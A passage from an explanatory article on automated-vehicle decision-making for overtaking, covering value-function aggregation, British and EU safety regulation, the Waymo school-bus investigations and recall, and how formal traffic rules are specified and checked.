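| B | Pass later | Pass now | Wait |
| C | Pass now | Wait | Pass later |

Two of the three prefer waiting to passing later, two prefer passing later to passing now, and two prefer passing now to waiting. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no value function can match all of them. This is a well-known problem in voting theory. To get a ranking, a designer has to choose a way to combine the votes, and different ways can produce different winners.

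### What regulators require

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised self-driving car to be capable of travelling safely and legally. The Act defines travelling "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. In Expected Act Utilitarianism, this is a limit on a probability, like the requirement to avoid a collision with a probability of at least 99.99%, although the Act's definition doesn't give a number.

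The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government announced that it intended to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

The comparison with a careful human also appears in liability law. Sartor and colleagues argue that manufacturers or programmers should be liable for a highly automated car that performs worse than a human taking due care. They also cite a 2022 change to the Highway Code, under which the person in a self-driving vehicle is not responsible for how it drives while it is driving itself in a valid situation.

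This standard rules out some value functions for passing. A careful and competent driver doesn't pull out before a blind bend to save a minute, so weights that would require a car to do so are wrong. But two such drivers might reasonably disagree about whether to pass a car travelling at 18 m/s on a clear road, and either choice would meet the standard. If regulators compare safety over all driving, a car that is unusually good at junctions could meet the standard while being worse than a human at passing.

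European Union rules from 2022 require fully automated vehicles to comply with traffic rules and give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. If the ego passed one vehicle an hour and passing were its only source of fatal risk, the risk of death per pass could be at most one in ten million. Valuing a collision at −100,000 in the earlier example allowed a collision risk of about one in 20,000. Even if only one in ten collisions were fatal, the risk of death per pass would be about 50 times the limit.

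Jian and colleagues describe oversight elsewhere as lagging behind deployment and often reacting to incidents. The measures they list include compulsory incident reports, investigations, software recalls and pilot tests. China has also required regulatory approval for updates to automated driving software since 2025. When oversight comes after deployment, the manufacturer decides the rules and preferences first, and a regulator may find out only later that the decision was wrong.

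### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American law on school buses is very clear. On a two-lane road, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, and they must not pass it until the lights go off or the bus moves away.

In October 2025 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation (PE25-013) into how Waymo's driverless taxis behave around stopped school buses. In an earlier incident in Atlanta, a Waymo car had stopped and then driven round a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct their software (recall 25E-084). The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had updated its cars, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened a separate investigation.

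Any human driver would have known the rule, so the school bus case is mainly evidence about compliance. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* separates checking that the formal rules are right from checking that the car follows them. We can't tell which check would fail just from the fact that a car passed a school bus.

The formula could be wrong. Suppose an engineer wrote □(school-bus-flashing → ◇stopped), meaning that whenever the bus's lights flash, the ego eventually stops. An ego that stops and then drives around the bus while the lights are still flashing satisfies this formula, so the engineer has to add that the ego stays stopped until the lights go off.

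A correct formula still depends on the car recognising the bus and its lights. Manas and colleagues describe a system that retrieves the law on school buses when the car approaches one with flashing lights. A language model then concludes that the car should stop. If the cameras miss the lights, the system does not retrieve the law. A car that derives its duties from preferences has the same weakness, because if it missed the lights it would treat the school bus like any other stationary bus.

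Other automated cars also break clear rules. Jian and colleagues monitored 20 automated driving systems from research institutions during a competition in China, and 17 of them (85%) made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, including crossing double solid yellow lines. The organisers had designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so the figure does not measure how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic.

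The way a regulator counts violations also matters. Waymo reported more than 14 million trips in 2025, and most of them probably involved no stopped school bus. Violations per trip could therefore look negligible even if the cars often broke the rule when they met one. As with the emergency-lane rule in the German motorway study, the useful figure is how often cars break the rule when it applies.

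For a car that does recognise the bus, a designer could correct the earlier value function by subtracting 1,000 points for passing a school bus with flashing lights. Passing would then be worth −1,060, and the ego would wait the 90 s. But if the bus broke down with its lights flashing and the expected delay exceeded 1,060 s (about 18 minutes), the ego would again have a duty to pass. If the designer made the rule a constraint instead, the ego would wait until the lights went off, the bus moved away or someone authorised it to pass.
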